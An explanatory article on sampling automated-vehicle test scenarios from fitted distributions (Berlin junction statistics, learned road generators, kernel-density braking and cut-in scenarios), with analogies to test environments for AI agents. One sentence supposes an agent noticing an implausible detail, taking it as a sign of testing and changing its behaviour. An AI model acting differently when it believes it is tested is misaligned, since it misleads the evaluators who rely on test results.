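# Sampling test environments from fitted distributions: what automated-vehicle testing offers AI agent evaluation

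## Scenario-based testing of automated vehicles and the environments used to test AI agents

Scenario-based testing checks an automated vehicle against short, defined traffic situations, mostly in simulation, instead of waiting for problems to occur during ordinary driving. Engineers describe a type of situation, such as a left turn at a T-junction, with a few parameters and run many versions with different values. To get the values, they can fit probability distributions to measurements of real roads and traffic, then sample from those distributions.

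AI agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks such as searching files, filling in forms and changing records. Their developers also test them in artificial environments, which they want to be varied and realistic. The published evidence on whether automated-vehicle testing practice carries over to agents is mostly indirect. Testers in both fields call the vehicle or agent they are evaluating the "system under test".

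### Why test driving is not enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, argues on statistical grounds against relying on test driving. US traffic killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. The report calculates how far an automated vehicle must drive without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ, and doing so gives a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), which comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

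That is a lower bound, since real vehicles will have some fatal crashes. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

Ten years on, the mileage figures look less discouraging. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 94% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. It still gave no comparison for fatal crashes alone, because the miles were too few for a statistically significant one. All of these miles were driven after release, and the comparison pools the software versions that the fleet has run over the years. Waymo decides by other means whether a new version is fit for the road before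 releasing it, and road miles can confirm that decision only afterward.

Some situations are also too dangerous to stage in traffic. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, give the example of a pedestrian crossing close in front of the car. A simulator can run such situations without endangering anyone, and simulation can cover far more miles than road testing. The survey cites more than 15 billion simulated miles at Waymo alone.

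In scenario-based testing, engineers derive test cases from a manageable number of scenario classes and leave out the long uneventful stretches between them, as Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* that the field turned to this approach in 2017. The PEGASUS research project made it a standard method in 2019, and a United Nations regulation now builds on it.

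Passing a finite set of scenarios supports a claim about how a vehicle will behave on the road only if the set leaves out nothing important, and Neurohr and colleagues see no way to guarantee that, since traffic keeps changing. A vehicle's image recognition can also fail after a tiny change in its input, which casts doubt on testers' common assumption that a small change in the situation makes a small change in the outcome.

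### From a sentence to a runnable test

Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in plain language, such as "the car turns left at a T-junction while another car approaches." A logical scenario describes the situation with parameters and their ranges, for instance a lane width of 3 to 4 m and an approach speed of 10 to 20 m/s. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, such as 3.4 m and 15 m/s, so a simulator can run it. Adding a pass criterion, such as no collision, makes the concrete scenario a test case.

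Neurohr and colleagues define a logical scenario more formally, as a set of parameters α₁ to αₙ, each with a range Vᵢ of real numbers. The ranges together span a space V₁ × … × Vₙ, and a concrete scenario is one point in it. The engineer may add constraints, and may also attach a probability distribution to each range or a single joint distribution to the whole space, which makes fitted sampling possible.

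A real junction has far more than two parameters, and a layer model groups them by type. In the five-layer version that Zhong and colleagues use, layer 1 is the road layout, including markings, curvature and surface. Layer 2 is signs and traffic lights, layer 3 is temporary changes such as construction sites, layer 4 is road users and their movements, and layer 5 is weather and light. The later six-layer model keeps the road layout in layer 1 and adds a layer for digital information, such as radio messages between vehicles. Most of the 32 papers that Zhong and colleagues collected vary the traffic in layer 4, while AsFault, a tool from 2019, varies only the road.

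How wide the ranges should be depends on where the developer intends the vehicle to work. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function" its operational design domain. That wording comes from the engineering society SAE and is used in *OpenODD*, a proposed language for describing such domains from ASAM, an association for standards in vehicle development. A motorway system's domain might be limited to a four-lane divided motorway in dry weather. ASAM distinguishes the domain from the actual conditions in the world, which will mostly differ from it, and from a scenario. For example, a domain may include a T-junction and passenger cars, while a scenario describes what the cars do there.

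When engineers sample test scenarios, the domain determines which roads they should measure. They also have to argue that the places where they collected data represent the whole domain.

### What an agent acts on

An agent environment consists of the tools, data, rules and simulated users that an agent works with during a test, and the method for scoring the agent. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) models it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a system whose hidden state changes, partly at random, with each action the agent takes.

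For example, an agent might handle returns for a shop through a customer database. The state is everything in the database (customers, orders, payments and stock) plus whatever the customer wants but has not yet mentioned. The agent's actions are looking up an order, issuing a refund and writing to the customer. Its observations are the records its lookups return and the customer's replies, and it never sees the whole state. To score the agent, a program can compare the final database with what the shop's return policy required.

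The vocabulary of automated-vehicle testing fits this example fairly well. "A customer returns a damaged item" is a functional scenario. Adding ranges, such as one to five items and zero to sixty days since delivery, makes it a logical scenario, and choosing specific values, such as two items after 34 days, makes it a concrete one. The operational design domain might be returns within one country and below a certain sum. But Neurohr and colleagues define their ranges over real numbers. Days since delivery fit that definition, but the payment method is a category, and the wording of the customer's complaint is neither a number nor a category.

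Developers build such environments because letting an agent practise on real customers is expensive, risky and bad for privacy. But building them by hand is slow, and Li, Jin and colleagues add that hand-built environments cover too few situations. Sampling might help cover more of them.

### Fitted sampling in five steps

Published frameworks cut the procedure up in different ways, but it comes down to this:

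1. Choose the parameters. At the T-junction these might be the lane width, the angle between the roads and the speed of the approaching car; in the shop, the number of items, the days since delivery and the customer's earlier returns.
2. Measure the world. Road engineers have maps, accident records and recordings of ordinary traffic. A shop has its order history.
3. Fit distributions to the measurements. A marginal distribution describes one parameter alone. A joint distribution also keeps the dependencies, for example that traffic moves faster where lanes are wide.
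4. Draw variants. A computer picks a value for every parameter at random from the fitted distributions, and each draw is a new concrete scenario.
5. Run and score. The system under test goes through each variant, and a program checks the result against the criterion for passing.

Every step can introduce errors, and some of them stay invisible afterwards. If the angle between the roads is not a parameter, sampling more scenarios will not expose a fault that appears only at sharp angles. Distributions fitted to an order history from December describe Christmas shopping rather than orders throughout the year.

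Instead of drawing values at random from a fitted distribution, testers can also step through each range at equal intervals or try only the extremes. Neurohr and colleagues acknowledge that following the measured distributions gives more realistic scenarios, but they note that this approach assumes the most frequent situations matter most to the safety argument. An unlikely combination of values may cause a crash, and a sampler that follows the real frequencies will hardly ever produce it. Some methods therefore draw rare cases more often and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

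In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) examined whether an autopilot that passes a hard test will also pass easier versions of it, and whether one that completes a manoeuvre will also complete it from the states in between. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not satisfy these two properties. For such a system, success at one point in the parameter space is weak evidence about the neighbouring points, so testers need to draw many variants rather than a few hard ones.

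Each case below tests one or more of the five steps. The first is a study that sampled road layouts from map statistics of Berlin.

### What "realistic" can mean

People who call a test unrealistic may mean any of several faults, and a sampling method can fix one of them without fixing the others.

A test is valid if it runs, a competent system could pass it, and its verdict is correct. Li, Sifakis and colleagues divide wrong verdicts into false rejections and false acceptances. A car that cuts in too late for any braking to prevent a crash causes a false rejection, and they find that most methods that search for critical situations ignore what the tested vehicle can physically do. A green light that the vehicle can pass without changing speed can cause a false acceptance, because careful and reckless drivers do the same thing there. Both errors can also occur in tests of the returns agent.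 If the customer quotes an order number that the test's author forgot to put in the database, the agent will fail through no fault of its own. If the agent should refuse the refund but the scoring program checks only the database, an agent that does nothing will pass.

A situation is plausible if it could occur in real use. Zhou and colleagues warn that language models can write driving scenarios that read well but contain trajectories no vehicle could follow. In the shop, the equivalent is a parcel that arrives before the customer has ordered it. A situation can be plausible without being valid, as with late cut-ins, which do happen on real roads. An implausible situation can also be valid, since an agent could process the impossible parcel without difficulty, unless it took the error as a sign that it was being tested and changed its behaviour.

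A set of tests is representative if each kind of situation appears in it in the same proportion as in real use, so the term doesn't apply to a single test. If T-junctions make up a third of the junctions in the domain but only a twentieth of those in the tests, the overall pass rate will be misleading even if each test is valid and plausible. The same is true if half the simulated customers try to cheat the shop but only one in a hundred real customers does.

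A simulated environment's fidelity is how closely its responses match those of the real one. Replaying a recording is the simplest way to get lifelike traffic, but Zhong and colleagues note that a replay quickly becomes unrealistic once the vehicle under test departs from the recorded path. If the vehicle brakes early, the car behind continues as recorded and hits it. A simulated refund tool has the same defect if it always succeeds immediately but the shop's real payment service sometimes times out.

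Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised, such as the share of junction types in the domain or of clauses in the return policy. The figure is only as good as the list of situations it is based on, and ASAM acknowledges that no list of road attributes can be exhaustive. Coverage can also conflict with representativeness, because a clause that applies to one return in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 representative draws.

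Researchers who build agent environments use partly different terms. Li, Jin and colleagues sort their field's quality checks into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity, and consider only correctness well established. They have no separate category for how often a situation occurs in real use, which is what fitted sampling mainly helps to reproduce.

### Where no physics limits the draw

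Physical limits help testers rule out unrealistic road scenarios. Friction limits how hard a car can brake, and a lane must be at least as wide as a car. Generators still sometimes produce impossible trajectories, but testers can find them by calculation because the limits are known and are the same in every city.

Physics does not limit what a database can contain. A database can store a delivery date that falls before the order date as easily as any other date. Agent environments do have constraints. Payments have to add up, stock runs out, and the shop's policy rules out most of what a customer could ask for. But people wrote these rules, they differ from shop to shop, and a sampler will enforce only those that somebody has measured or written in. This raises the question of whether the five steps still work when physics does not limit what a sampler can draw.

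## Berlin junctions: sampling road layouts from map statistics

In *Road Network Variation Based on HD Map Analysis*, Becker, Geller and Eckstein (2022) tried fitted sampling on the streets of Berlin. They measured thousands of junctions on a detailed digital map, plotted the distribution of each parameter and extended an existing tool to draw new junctions at random. They varied only the road layout, not the traffic, so their study is useful for seeing how much information about roads a sampler needs to produce usable layouts.

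### Measuring the junctions

Becker and colleagues used a map from the company HERE because it records the course of each lane to the centimetre, which Google Maps and OpenStreetMap do not. A coarse layer of the map stores streets as links between nodes, and a fine layer stores each lane as a chain of points. The analysis program goes through the map in tiles of roughly 1.5 by 2.5 km, finding the junctions in the coarse layer and then looking up their lanes in the fine one. For Berlin it processed 49 tiles covering 183.75 square kilometres, about a fifth of the city.

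Next, the program sorts the junctions into types. It keeps only those with three or four arms, which excludes roundabouts and motorway exits. If the angle between two arms is between 150 and 210 degrees, it treats them as one continuous road. A T-junction is a continuous road with one side road, and an X-junction is two continuous roads that cross. The Berlin tiles contained 5,131 T-junctions and 1,379 X-junctions, and two other types were so rare that Becker and colleagues ignored them. The program also renumbers the arms so that arm 1 of a T-junction is always the side road, which keeps the statistics for arm 1 from mixing side roads with main roads.

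T-junctions make up 79% of this collection. Chan, Donner and Lämmer (2011), in *Urban road networks*, analysed 20 of Germany's largest cities using another company's map and found that 75% of junctions had three arms and 24% had four. The shares are similar, so the extraction seems to work, at least for counting junctions.

The map does not store how sharply a lane bends, so the program calculates it. Curvature is the reciprocal of the radius, so a curve with a radius of 20 m has a curvature of 0.05 per metre. For a lane with coordinates x and y, the formula is

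κ = (x′y″ − y′x″) / (x′² + y′²)^(3/2),

where x′ and y′ are the first derivatives along the lane and x″ and y″ the second. A chain of points has no derivatives, so the program approximates them from the differences between neighbouring points. Some of the resulting curvatures exceed 0.5 per metre, which means a radius below 2 m, tighter than an ordinary car can turn. Becker and colleagues suspect that narrow curves contain too few points for the approximation to work. If an engineer fitted a distribution to the raw values, the sampler would go on to build these errors into new roads.

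### What the distributions look like

Most of the plots are as expected for a German city. Right turns are sharper than left turns because cars drive on the right. The span of a junction arm (the distance from the centre of the junction to the start of the turning lanes) is almost normally distributed, with a peak at about 7 m for arms with two or three lanes. Arms with more lanes tend to have larger spans, so a sampler that draws span and lane count independently will sometimes place a wide road in a junction that is too small for it.

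The lane widths are harder to trust. Across 44,265 lanes inside Berlin junctions, the mean width is 3.66 m, with a tall peak at 3.5 m, the width in Germany's road-building regulations. The builders may have followed the regulations, but Becker and colleagues point out that the map may also contain 3.5 m as a standard value for lanes that nobody measured. In that case, the real widths vary more than the recorded ones, and a distribution fitted to the data would produce too few narrow lanes.

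In the smaller city of Aachen, the mean lane width was 3.54 m, so a distribution fitted to Berlin would make Aachen's lanes 12 cm too wide on average. Angle distributions seem to transfer better between cities. Chan and colleagues found almost the same distribution of angles in all 20 cities, although the cities look quite different on a large scale. An engineer whose operational design domain covers several German cities might be able to measure angles in just one of them, but would have to measure lane widths in each.

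### Three angles that must add up

The angles around a junction sum to 360 degrees, so at a T-junction any two of them determine the third. At T-junctions in Berlin, two of the angles cluster around 90 degrees and the third around 180. Drawing three values independently from a single distribution of all these angles gives two near 90 and one near 180 with probability 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/9. The other 5/9 of draws add up to roughly 270, 450 or 540 degrees, which is impossible at a flat junction. Even a draw with the right mix will almost never sum to exactly 360 degrees; for example, 94, 91 and 178 add up to 363.

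Fitting a normal distribution to the pooled angles makes matters worse. Three angles that sum to 360 degrees have a mean of 120, whatever the shape of the junction, so the fitted curve would peak at 120 degrees, in the gap between the two real peaks. The mean angle of 90.02 degrees at Berlin's X-junctions means little for the same reason, since four angles that sum to 360 degrees always average 90.

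The remedy is to choose parameters that cannot contradict each other. *Generation of Complex Road Networks Using a Simplified Logical Description* (Becker, Ruß and colleagues, 2020) describes the earlier road generator that the Berlin study extended. In that generator, the engineer can define a T-junction as a main road and a side road that meets it at an angle α. If the main road is straight and the sampler draws 80 degrees for α, the other two angles must be 100 and 180 degrees. A single normal distribution around 90 degrees is a reasonable first choice for α, though it may get the tails wrong. Chan and colleagues fitted a more flexible family of curves, proportional to exp(−|(θ − θ₀)/τ|ᵃ), where θ₀ is the peak and τ the spread. The normal distribution is the special case a = 2, and they did not estimate a.

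### Drawing a road from a template

To generate roads, the engineer writes a template, a short description of a road network with named variables in place of some of the numbers. The tool draws a value for each variable, calculates the remaining geometry and writes a file in OpenDRIVE, an open standard format that most driving simulators can read. In one example from Becker, Ruß and colleagues, a 32-line template for an X-junction produces 870 lines of OpenDRIVE.

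The tool's documentation from RWTH Aachen, the university where the engineers work, describes three types of variable:

- A normal variable has a mean and a standard deviation. A mean of 1.57 and a standard deviation of 0.12, read as radians, would give angles of about 90 degrees, give or take 7.
- A uniform variable is equally likely to take any value between a minimum and a maximum, such as a road length between 100 and 150 m.
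- A dependent variable follows from other variables by a formula that the engineer writes into the template.

Bends between junctions need the third type. The generator builds a bend from a spiral, an arc and a second spiral. Along the first spiral the curvature rises evenly from zero to that of the arc, and along the second it falls back to zero, so a driver can turn the steering wheel smoothly. The change in heading is the average curvature multiplied by the length, and a spiral's average curvature is half its maximum. Becker, Geller and Eckstein therefore calculate the total change in heading as

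Δψ = (κ₁/2)·l₁ + κₐ·lₐ + (κ₂/2)·l₂,

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the maximum curvatures of the spirals, κₐ is the curvature of the arc, and l₁, l₂ and lₐ are the lengths.

Suppose the road between two junctions has to turn through 90 degrees, or π/2 ≈ 1.571 radians. The arc has a curvature of 0.05 per metre and each spiral is 10 m long. Each spiral contributes 0.05/2 × 10 = 0.25 radians, so the arc has to supply the remaining 1.071 radians and must be 1.071/0.05, or about 21.4 m, long. If the tool sampled the arc length independently and got 30 m, the road would turn through about 115 degrees and reach the next junction at the wrong angle.

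The engineer also has to limit the range of the curvature. Above 0.157 per metre, the two spirals alone turn the road through more than 90 degrees, and the formula returns a negative length for the arc.

These three types of variable describe Berlin only crudely. Neither of the random types can reproduce a distribution with two peaks, or the spike at 3.5 m in the lane widths. The tool also includes only the dependencies that an engineer knows about and writes down, whereas a joint density estimated from the data, as in the braking and cut-in studies discussed later, can capture others. Becker, Geller and Eckstein fitted nothing to the distances between junctions or to their order, so a network assembled from their junctions has realistic junctions but arbitrary spacing and order.

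### Whether varied roads expose faults

Becker, Geller and Eckstein loaded some of their generated networks into the commercial simulator CarMaker to see whether a prototype driving function would have difficulty as the road changed. They don't report how many runs or failures there were. Their study therefore shows that the first four steps of fitted sampling work for junctions, but not whether the fifth finds failures.

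In *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function* (Konthala, Becker and Eckstein, 2024), two of the same engineers and a co-author later ran a prototype driving function through 1,460 variations of three templates: a curve, a T-junction and a more complex road that combines the two. They scored each run from 0 to 1, mainly on how smoothly the vehicle accelerated, braked and steered and on whether it stopped at its target. The average was 0.82 for T-junctions and 0.74 for curves but 0.61 for the combined road, where the vehicle crashed many times, especially in sharp curves with narrow lanes. Testing curves and junctions only separately would have given a developer little warning of these failures.

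On simple curves, every right-hand run succeeded and six left-hand runs failed. The function failed in left-hand curves with a radius below about 86 m when lanes were 4 m wide, 118 m when they were 3.75 m wide, and 177 m when they were 3.5 m wide. Narrowing the lanes by half a metre roughly doubled the minimum radius, so testers who varied the radius only on wide lanes would have missed the failures that occurred in gentler curves on narrower lanes.

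However, Konthala and colleagues varied their values over ranges they chose themselves, such as radii of 50 to 500 m, and did not fit distributions to a map. Variation alone was enough to find these faults. A fitted distribution would also show how much they matter, by estimating how many left-hand curves in the operational design domain combine 3.5 m lanes with a radius below 177 m. If there are hardly any, the developer might restrict the domain instead of repairing the function. Neither study calculated how common such curves are.

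### Learning whole layouts

A template fixes the type of road before sampling starts. *RoadGen* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) loosens this restriction by joining ready-made parts of eight parameterised types. *DiffRoad* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce whole layouts without a list of road parameters.

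They collected 26,402 roads from Singapore, 71,484 from the United Kingdom and 149,561 from Japan, all from OpenStreetMap. Each layout consists of twelve roads near the centre of an intersection, a pick-up and drop-off zone, a roundabout or a flyover, and each road is a sequence of points. During training, a program adds noise to these points in up to 500 steps. After t steps a real layout x₀ has become

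xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ shrinks towards zero as t grows. The network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a new layout, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a request such as "three three-way intersections". Nobody has to write down that angles sum to 360 degrees, because roads drawn as points on a plane obey that rule wherever they meet.

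They may fail to meet properly, though, or run over each other. Zhou, Wang and colleagues therefore score every generated layout with S = 100 − (w₁ + λw₂). Here w₁ measures continuity, as the difference between real and generated roads in how quickly the curvature changes. The second term, w₂, measures reasonableness, as the proportion of roads that overlap, and λ is a weight that they set to 1. The screen rejected between a tenth and two fifths of the layouts, depending on the type:

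| Type of layout | Generated | Usable | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 494,894 | 420,659 | 85% |
| Pick-up and drop-off zone | 12,564 | 10,980 | 87% |
| Roundabout | 113,738 | 102,284 | 90% |
| Flyover | 109,082 | 65,094 | 60% |

Screening improves validity, but it can make the layouts less representative. Flyovers make up 15% of the generated layouts and 11% of the usable ones, so if the generated set had matched the real proportions, the screened set would not. Zhou, Wang and colleagues also compared generated and real road lengths using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In Japan it rose from 0.0015 without the screen to 0.0026 with it, while in Singapore and the United Kingdom it fell slightly.

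Even after screening, DiffRoad matched real road lengths far better than two older kinds of generative network. In Singapore its divergence was 0.0017, against 0.065 and 0.051 for the other two. Its lead was at most a few percent on the distance between generated and real road points. These measures do not cover lane widths or junction angles, so the results do not settle whether DiffRoad's junctions are more realistic than those from a carefully fitted template. Zhou, Wang and colleagues describe individual simulator runs as evidence that its roads expose faults, including one in which a vehicle hit the edge of the road in a pick-up zone after 11.8 seconds, but they do not give a failure rate either.

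Learned generators have improved since then. In *ControlMap*, Farag, Wäldele and Yao (2026) give a diffusion model the street layout of a real place from OpenStreetMap, and the model fills in the lanes. They trained it on Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore and tested it on Boston. Compared with maps from the same kind of model without a street layout, its maps were much closer to the real ones in how well a car could navigate them, but further off in the small branches and connecting lanes, which OpenStreetMap often omits. The approach is attractive for testers because the mix of layouts can come directly from a cheap map of the intended domain, and the model has to invent only the detail.

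*RoadWeaver* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates whole districts. Its model, trained on about 58,000 map samples, each roughly 2 by 2 km, from 144 cities, produces only the main roads. Hand-written rules then add the side streets and lanes. Lane ends that should meet are on average 0.24 m apart, compared with more than 4 m for the three other generators tested. Li, Chen and colleagues treat a lower share of dead ends as better, and report 10.7% for their maps. But a representative map would have as many cul-de-sacs as the city it imitates.

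### What rules out an impossible road

Most of the rules for rejecting bad roads come from geometry, building regulations or the file format. Physics only limits how tightly a car can turn and how fast it can take a bend.

Geometry rules out layouts with angles that do not add up, roads that overlap or lanes that do not meet. The Aachen generator also requires curvature to change without jumps along a road, except inside junctions, where cars drive slowly. A valid OpenDRIVE file can still describe an impossible road, as can happen with roundabouts, which the Berlin study left out. OpenDRIVE lets roads join only at their ends. Ikram, Muktadir and Whitehead (2023) explain in *Procedural Generation of Complex Roundabouts for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that if a designer builds the circle from two half-circles, the approach roads can link to it at only two points, and they overlap other roads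 on the way there. Their generator cuts the circle into many short pieces, so each approach road can join one nearby.

Building regulations are stricter. German motorways of one design class must have curve radii of at least 720 m. *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (Ponn, Lanz and Diermeyer, 2020) uses that limit, along with others for crests and dips, while searching for the road shape on which a car's sensors perform worst. Without the limits, the search could produce a road that nobody would build. DiffRoad's training data contain no heights, so it calculates the slopes of flyovers with a formula that includes the legal maximum gradient, for example 5% at 80 km/h. Regulations can also exclude real roads. The mean lane in Berlin is 16 cm wider than the standard 3.5 m, so a generator that allowed only the standard width would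 discard many real streets.

Some of the strongest regularities in road layouts are not required by any rule. A side road could physically meet a main road at 50 degrees, but Chan and colleagues explain the preference for right angles by cost and convenience: the perpendicular is the shortest connection to an existing road, rectangular plots suit buildings, and cars turn more easily at right angles. A sampler based only on physics and geometry would draw oblique junctions far too often, so it needs map data to get their frequency right.

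The last group of checks concerns the file. Becker, Geller and Eckstein compare their maps with the official OpenDRIVE schema, which specifies the elements a file may contain and how they nest. A file can pass this check and still have a gap between two lanes, or a lane whose neighbour does not link back to it. ASAM, which publishes the standard, now offers separate checking software for OpenDRIVE files. Driving the road is the most direct test. Becker, Ruß and colleagues sent a vehicle through selected tracks, and Li, Chen and colleagues used a route planner to search for ten routes on each of 100 generated maps. All the maps loaded without error, but the planner failed to find 13 of the 1,000 routes.

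## Braking and cut-in scenarios: fitting parameters jointly and checking the result

Speeds, distances and braking in traffic all change together over time, which creates more dependencies than an engineer could write into a template like the one for Berlin's junctions. To capture them, *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) fits all the parameters of a traffic scenario together. It also proposes a score for how well the scenarios drawn from the fit represent real ones.

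Their data came from one car with three radars and a camera. Twenty people drove it along a prescribed route, mostly on motorways, for 63 hours in total. A program then searched the recordings and found 1,150 cases in which the car ahead braked and 289 in which another car cut in from a neighbouring lane.

### Too few numbers or too many

An engineer could describe a braking scenario with four numbers: how much speed the car ahead loses, its final speed, how long the braking lasts, and the initial time gap between the two cars. The engineer would also have to assume a shape for the braking, such as a sine curve. Every generated car would then slow down in the same smooth way, whereas a real driver may brake, ease off and brake again.

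Recording the acceleration of the car ahead at 50 moments keeps that detail. With the duration, the initial speed and the initial time gap, each braking scenario becomes a list of 53 numbers. A cut-in takes 103, because both the other car's speed and its sideways position change over time.

Nobody can estimate a joint distribution of 53 parameters from about a thousand examples. Dividing each parameter's range into just ten intervals would give 10⁵³ combinations, almost all of them empty. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Engineers can't avoid it by treating the parameters as independent, because a car's acceleration at one moment depends on its acceleration just before.

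### From 53 numbers to four

De Gelder and colleagues therefore start with the long list and compress it by singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra that finds the directions in which data vary most. They approximate each scenario as

α ⊙ xᵢ ≈ μ + Σⱼ σⱼ vᵢⱼ uⱼ, with j running from 1 to d.

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for scenario i, α is a list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. μ is the average of the weighted lists. Each uⱼ is a pattern of deviation from that average, such as "longer, slower and with a larger gap", and σⱼ measures how much the scenarios vary along that pattern. vᵢⱼ is the amount of pattern j in scenario i, and d is the number of patterns kept.

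The weights put all parameters on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation. They also divide each of the 50 accelerations by √50, because otherwise the acceleration curve would count 50 times as much as the time gap.

The patterns and averages are the same for every scenario, so only the d numbers vᵢ₁ to vᵢd distinguish one scenario from another. The share of the variance explained by the first d patterns is the sum of the first d values of σⱼ² divided by the sum of all of them. For braking, one pattern explains 36.9%, two explain 63.0%, three 78.0% and four 90.4%. Using four patterns reduces the description of each braking scenario from 53 numbers to four.

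### Drawing a new scenario

The next step is to estimate how the four numbers are distributed. A normal distribution would impose a shape on them, so the team used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every observed scenario and averages the curves:

f(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖v − vᵢ‖² / 2h²).

Here f(v) is the estimated density at a point v, N is the number of observed scenarios, vᵢ holds the d numbers that describe scenario i, and ‖v − vᵢ‖ is the distance between the two points. The bandwidth h sets the width of the bells. If h is too small, the density concentrates at the observed scenarios, and if h is too large, the density blurs them together. To choose h, a program leaves out each scenario in turn and finds the single width at which the remaining scenarios best predict the omitted ones overall.

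To sample from this density, the computer picks one observed scenario at random, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation h to each of its d numbers, and converts the result back into 53 numbers with the first formula. All d numbers start from the same real scenario, so the sample largely preserves the dependencies between them. The acceleration curve also stays smooth, because the noise changes how much of each pattern the scenario contains, rather than changing each of the 50 accelerations separately.

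Testers sometimes want to fix a value, such as the starting speed, across all scenarios. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (De Gelder, Cator and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this while keeping the joint fit. The closer an observed scenario is to the required value, the more often the sampler picks it.

None of these steps uses a law of physics. The new scenarios resemble real traffic because they stay close to recorded traffic, and a shop's order history could serve the same purpose for an agent that handles returns. But categories such as the payment method would need different treatment, because there is no value between a card and an invoice.

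### Scoring the result without rewarding copies

To check the generated scenarios, de Gelder and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the observed ones before fitting. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the generated set and the held-out set. If each set is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other:

D(Z, G) = min Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ‖α ⊙ zᵢ − α ⊙ gⱼ‖.

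Z is the held-out set with members zᵢ, and G is the generated set with members gⱼ. Each set has a total mass of 1, divided equally among its members. Tᵢⱼ is the mass moved between gⱼ and zᵢ, and the minimum is over all ways of moving the mass.

On its own, this distance can score a generator that only copies its fitting data as well as one that produces new scenarios. Suppose testers have fitted a generator to two time gaps, 1.0 and 2.0 seconds, and held out two others, 1.2 and 2.4. If the generator repeats 1.0 and 2.0, its gaps differ from the held-out ones by 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, or 0.3 on average. Another generator draws 1.5 and 2.1, which each differ by 0.3, so its average is the same. But if the system under test fails only at gaps between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds, the second generator's 1.5-second gap will expose the fault, while the copying generator never will, however many scenarios it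 produces.

The representativeness metric breaks the tie by also measuring the distance to X, the training scenarios:

M = D(Z, G) + β [D(Z, G) − D(X, G)].

Lower scores are better. β sets the size of the penalty when a generator is closer to the training data than to the held-out data. With β = 0.25, as in the study, the copying generator scores 0.3 + 0.25 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.375. The other generator is 0.3 away from both sets, so it scores 0.3.

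On the braking data, the team trained on 920 scenarios, held out 230 and generated 10,000. They repeated this 200 times with different random splits. Redrawing observed scenarios gave a median score of about 0.967, and sampling from the fitted density with four patterns (d = 4) gave about 0.843. The distances to the held-out data were almost the same, so the difference came from the penalty. Keeping five or six patterns would have explained more of the variance, but going above four made the score worse. For cut-ins, with only 231 training scenarios, three patterns were best.

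The penalty is justified only if it brings the score closer to the true distance, which nobody can measure on real traffic, so the team built an artificial case. They treated their fitted density as the truth, drew small training and test sets from it, and compared the scores with the distance to a further 10,000 draws. Copying ranked first by plain distance to the small test set, but below fitted sampling by distance to the large set. Adding the penalty raised the score's correlation with the large-set distance from 0.974 to 0.992 for braking and from 0.824 to 0.987 for cut-ins. This supports the penalty well but the sampler less, because the artificial truth had exactly the form that the sampler assumes. The team also does not know why a β of about 0.25 works, so users with other data would have to repeat the exercise.

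### How much the joint fit contributes

The study compares eight ways of generating scenarios. "Fixed" parameters are the few an engineer would choose, with a sine curve for the braking or the lane change. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Parameters | Distribution | Fitted | Braking | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Kernel | Jointly | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Compressed | Kernel | Separately | 0.99 | 1.28 |
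| Compressed | Normal | Jointly | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Compressed | Normal | Separately | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Fixed | Kernel | Jointly | 2.65 | 1.70 |
| Fixed | Kernel | Separately | 2.31 | 1.67 |
| Fixed | Normal | Jointly | 2.58 | 1.71 |
| Fixed | Normal | Separately | 4.76 | 1.69 |

Joint fitting helped with braking but not with cut-ins, where there was less data and the bells had to be wider. Compression mattered more than joint fitting in both scenarios. It removes the linear correlations between the parameters, so fitting the compressed numbers separately loses only the more complicated dependencies. The comparison favours compression somewhat, because the metric measures distances over the same weighted numbers that the compression approximates.

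Many developers of newer generators check much less. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists the Wasserstein distance among the most common measures of realism, but developers often apply it to one attribute at a time. *AnchorDrive* (2026), which generates collisions for testing, averages separate distances for speed and acceleration. *CCFM* (2026) does the same with three attributes of motion.

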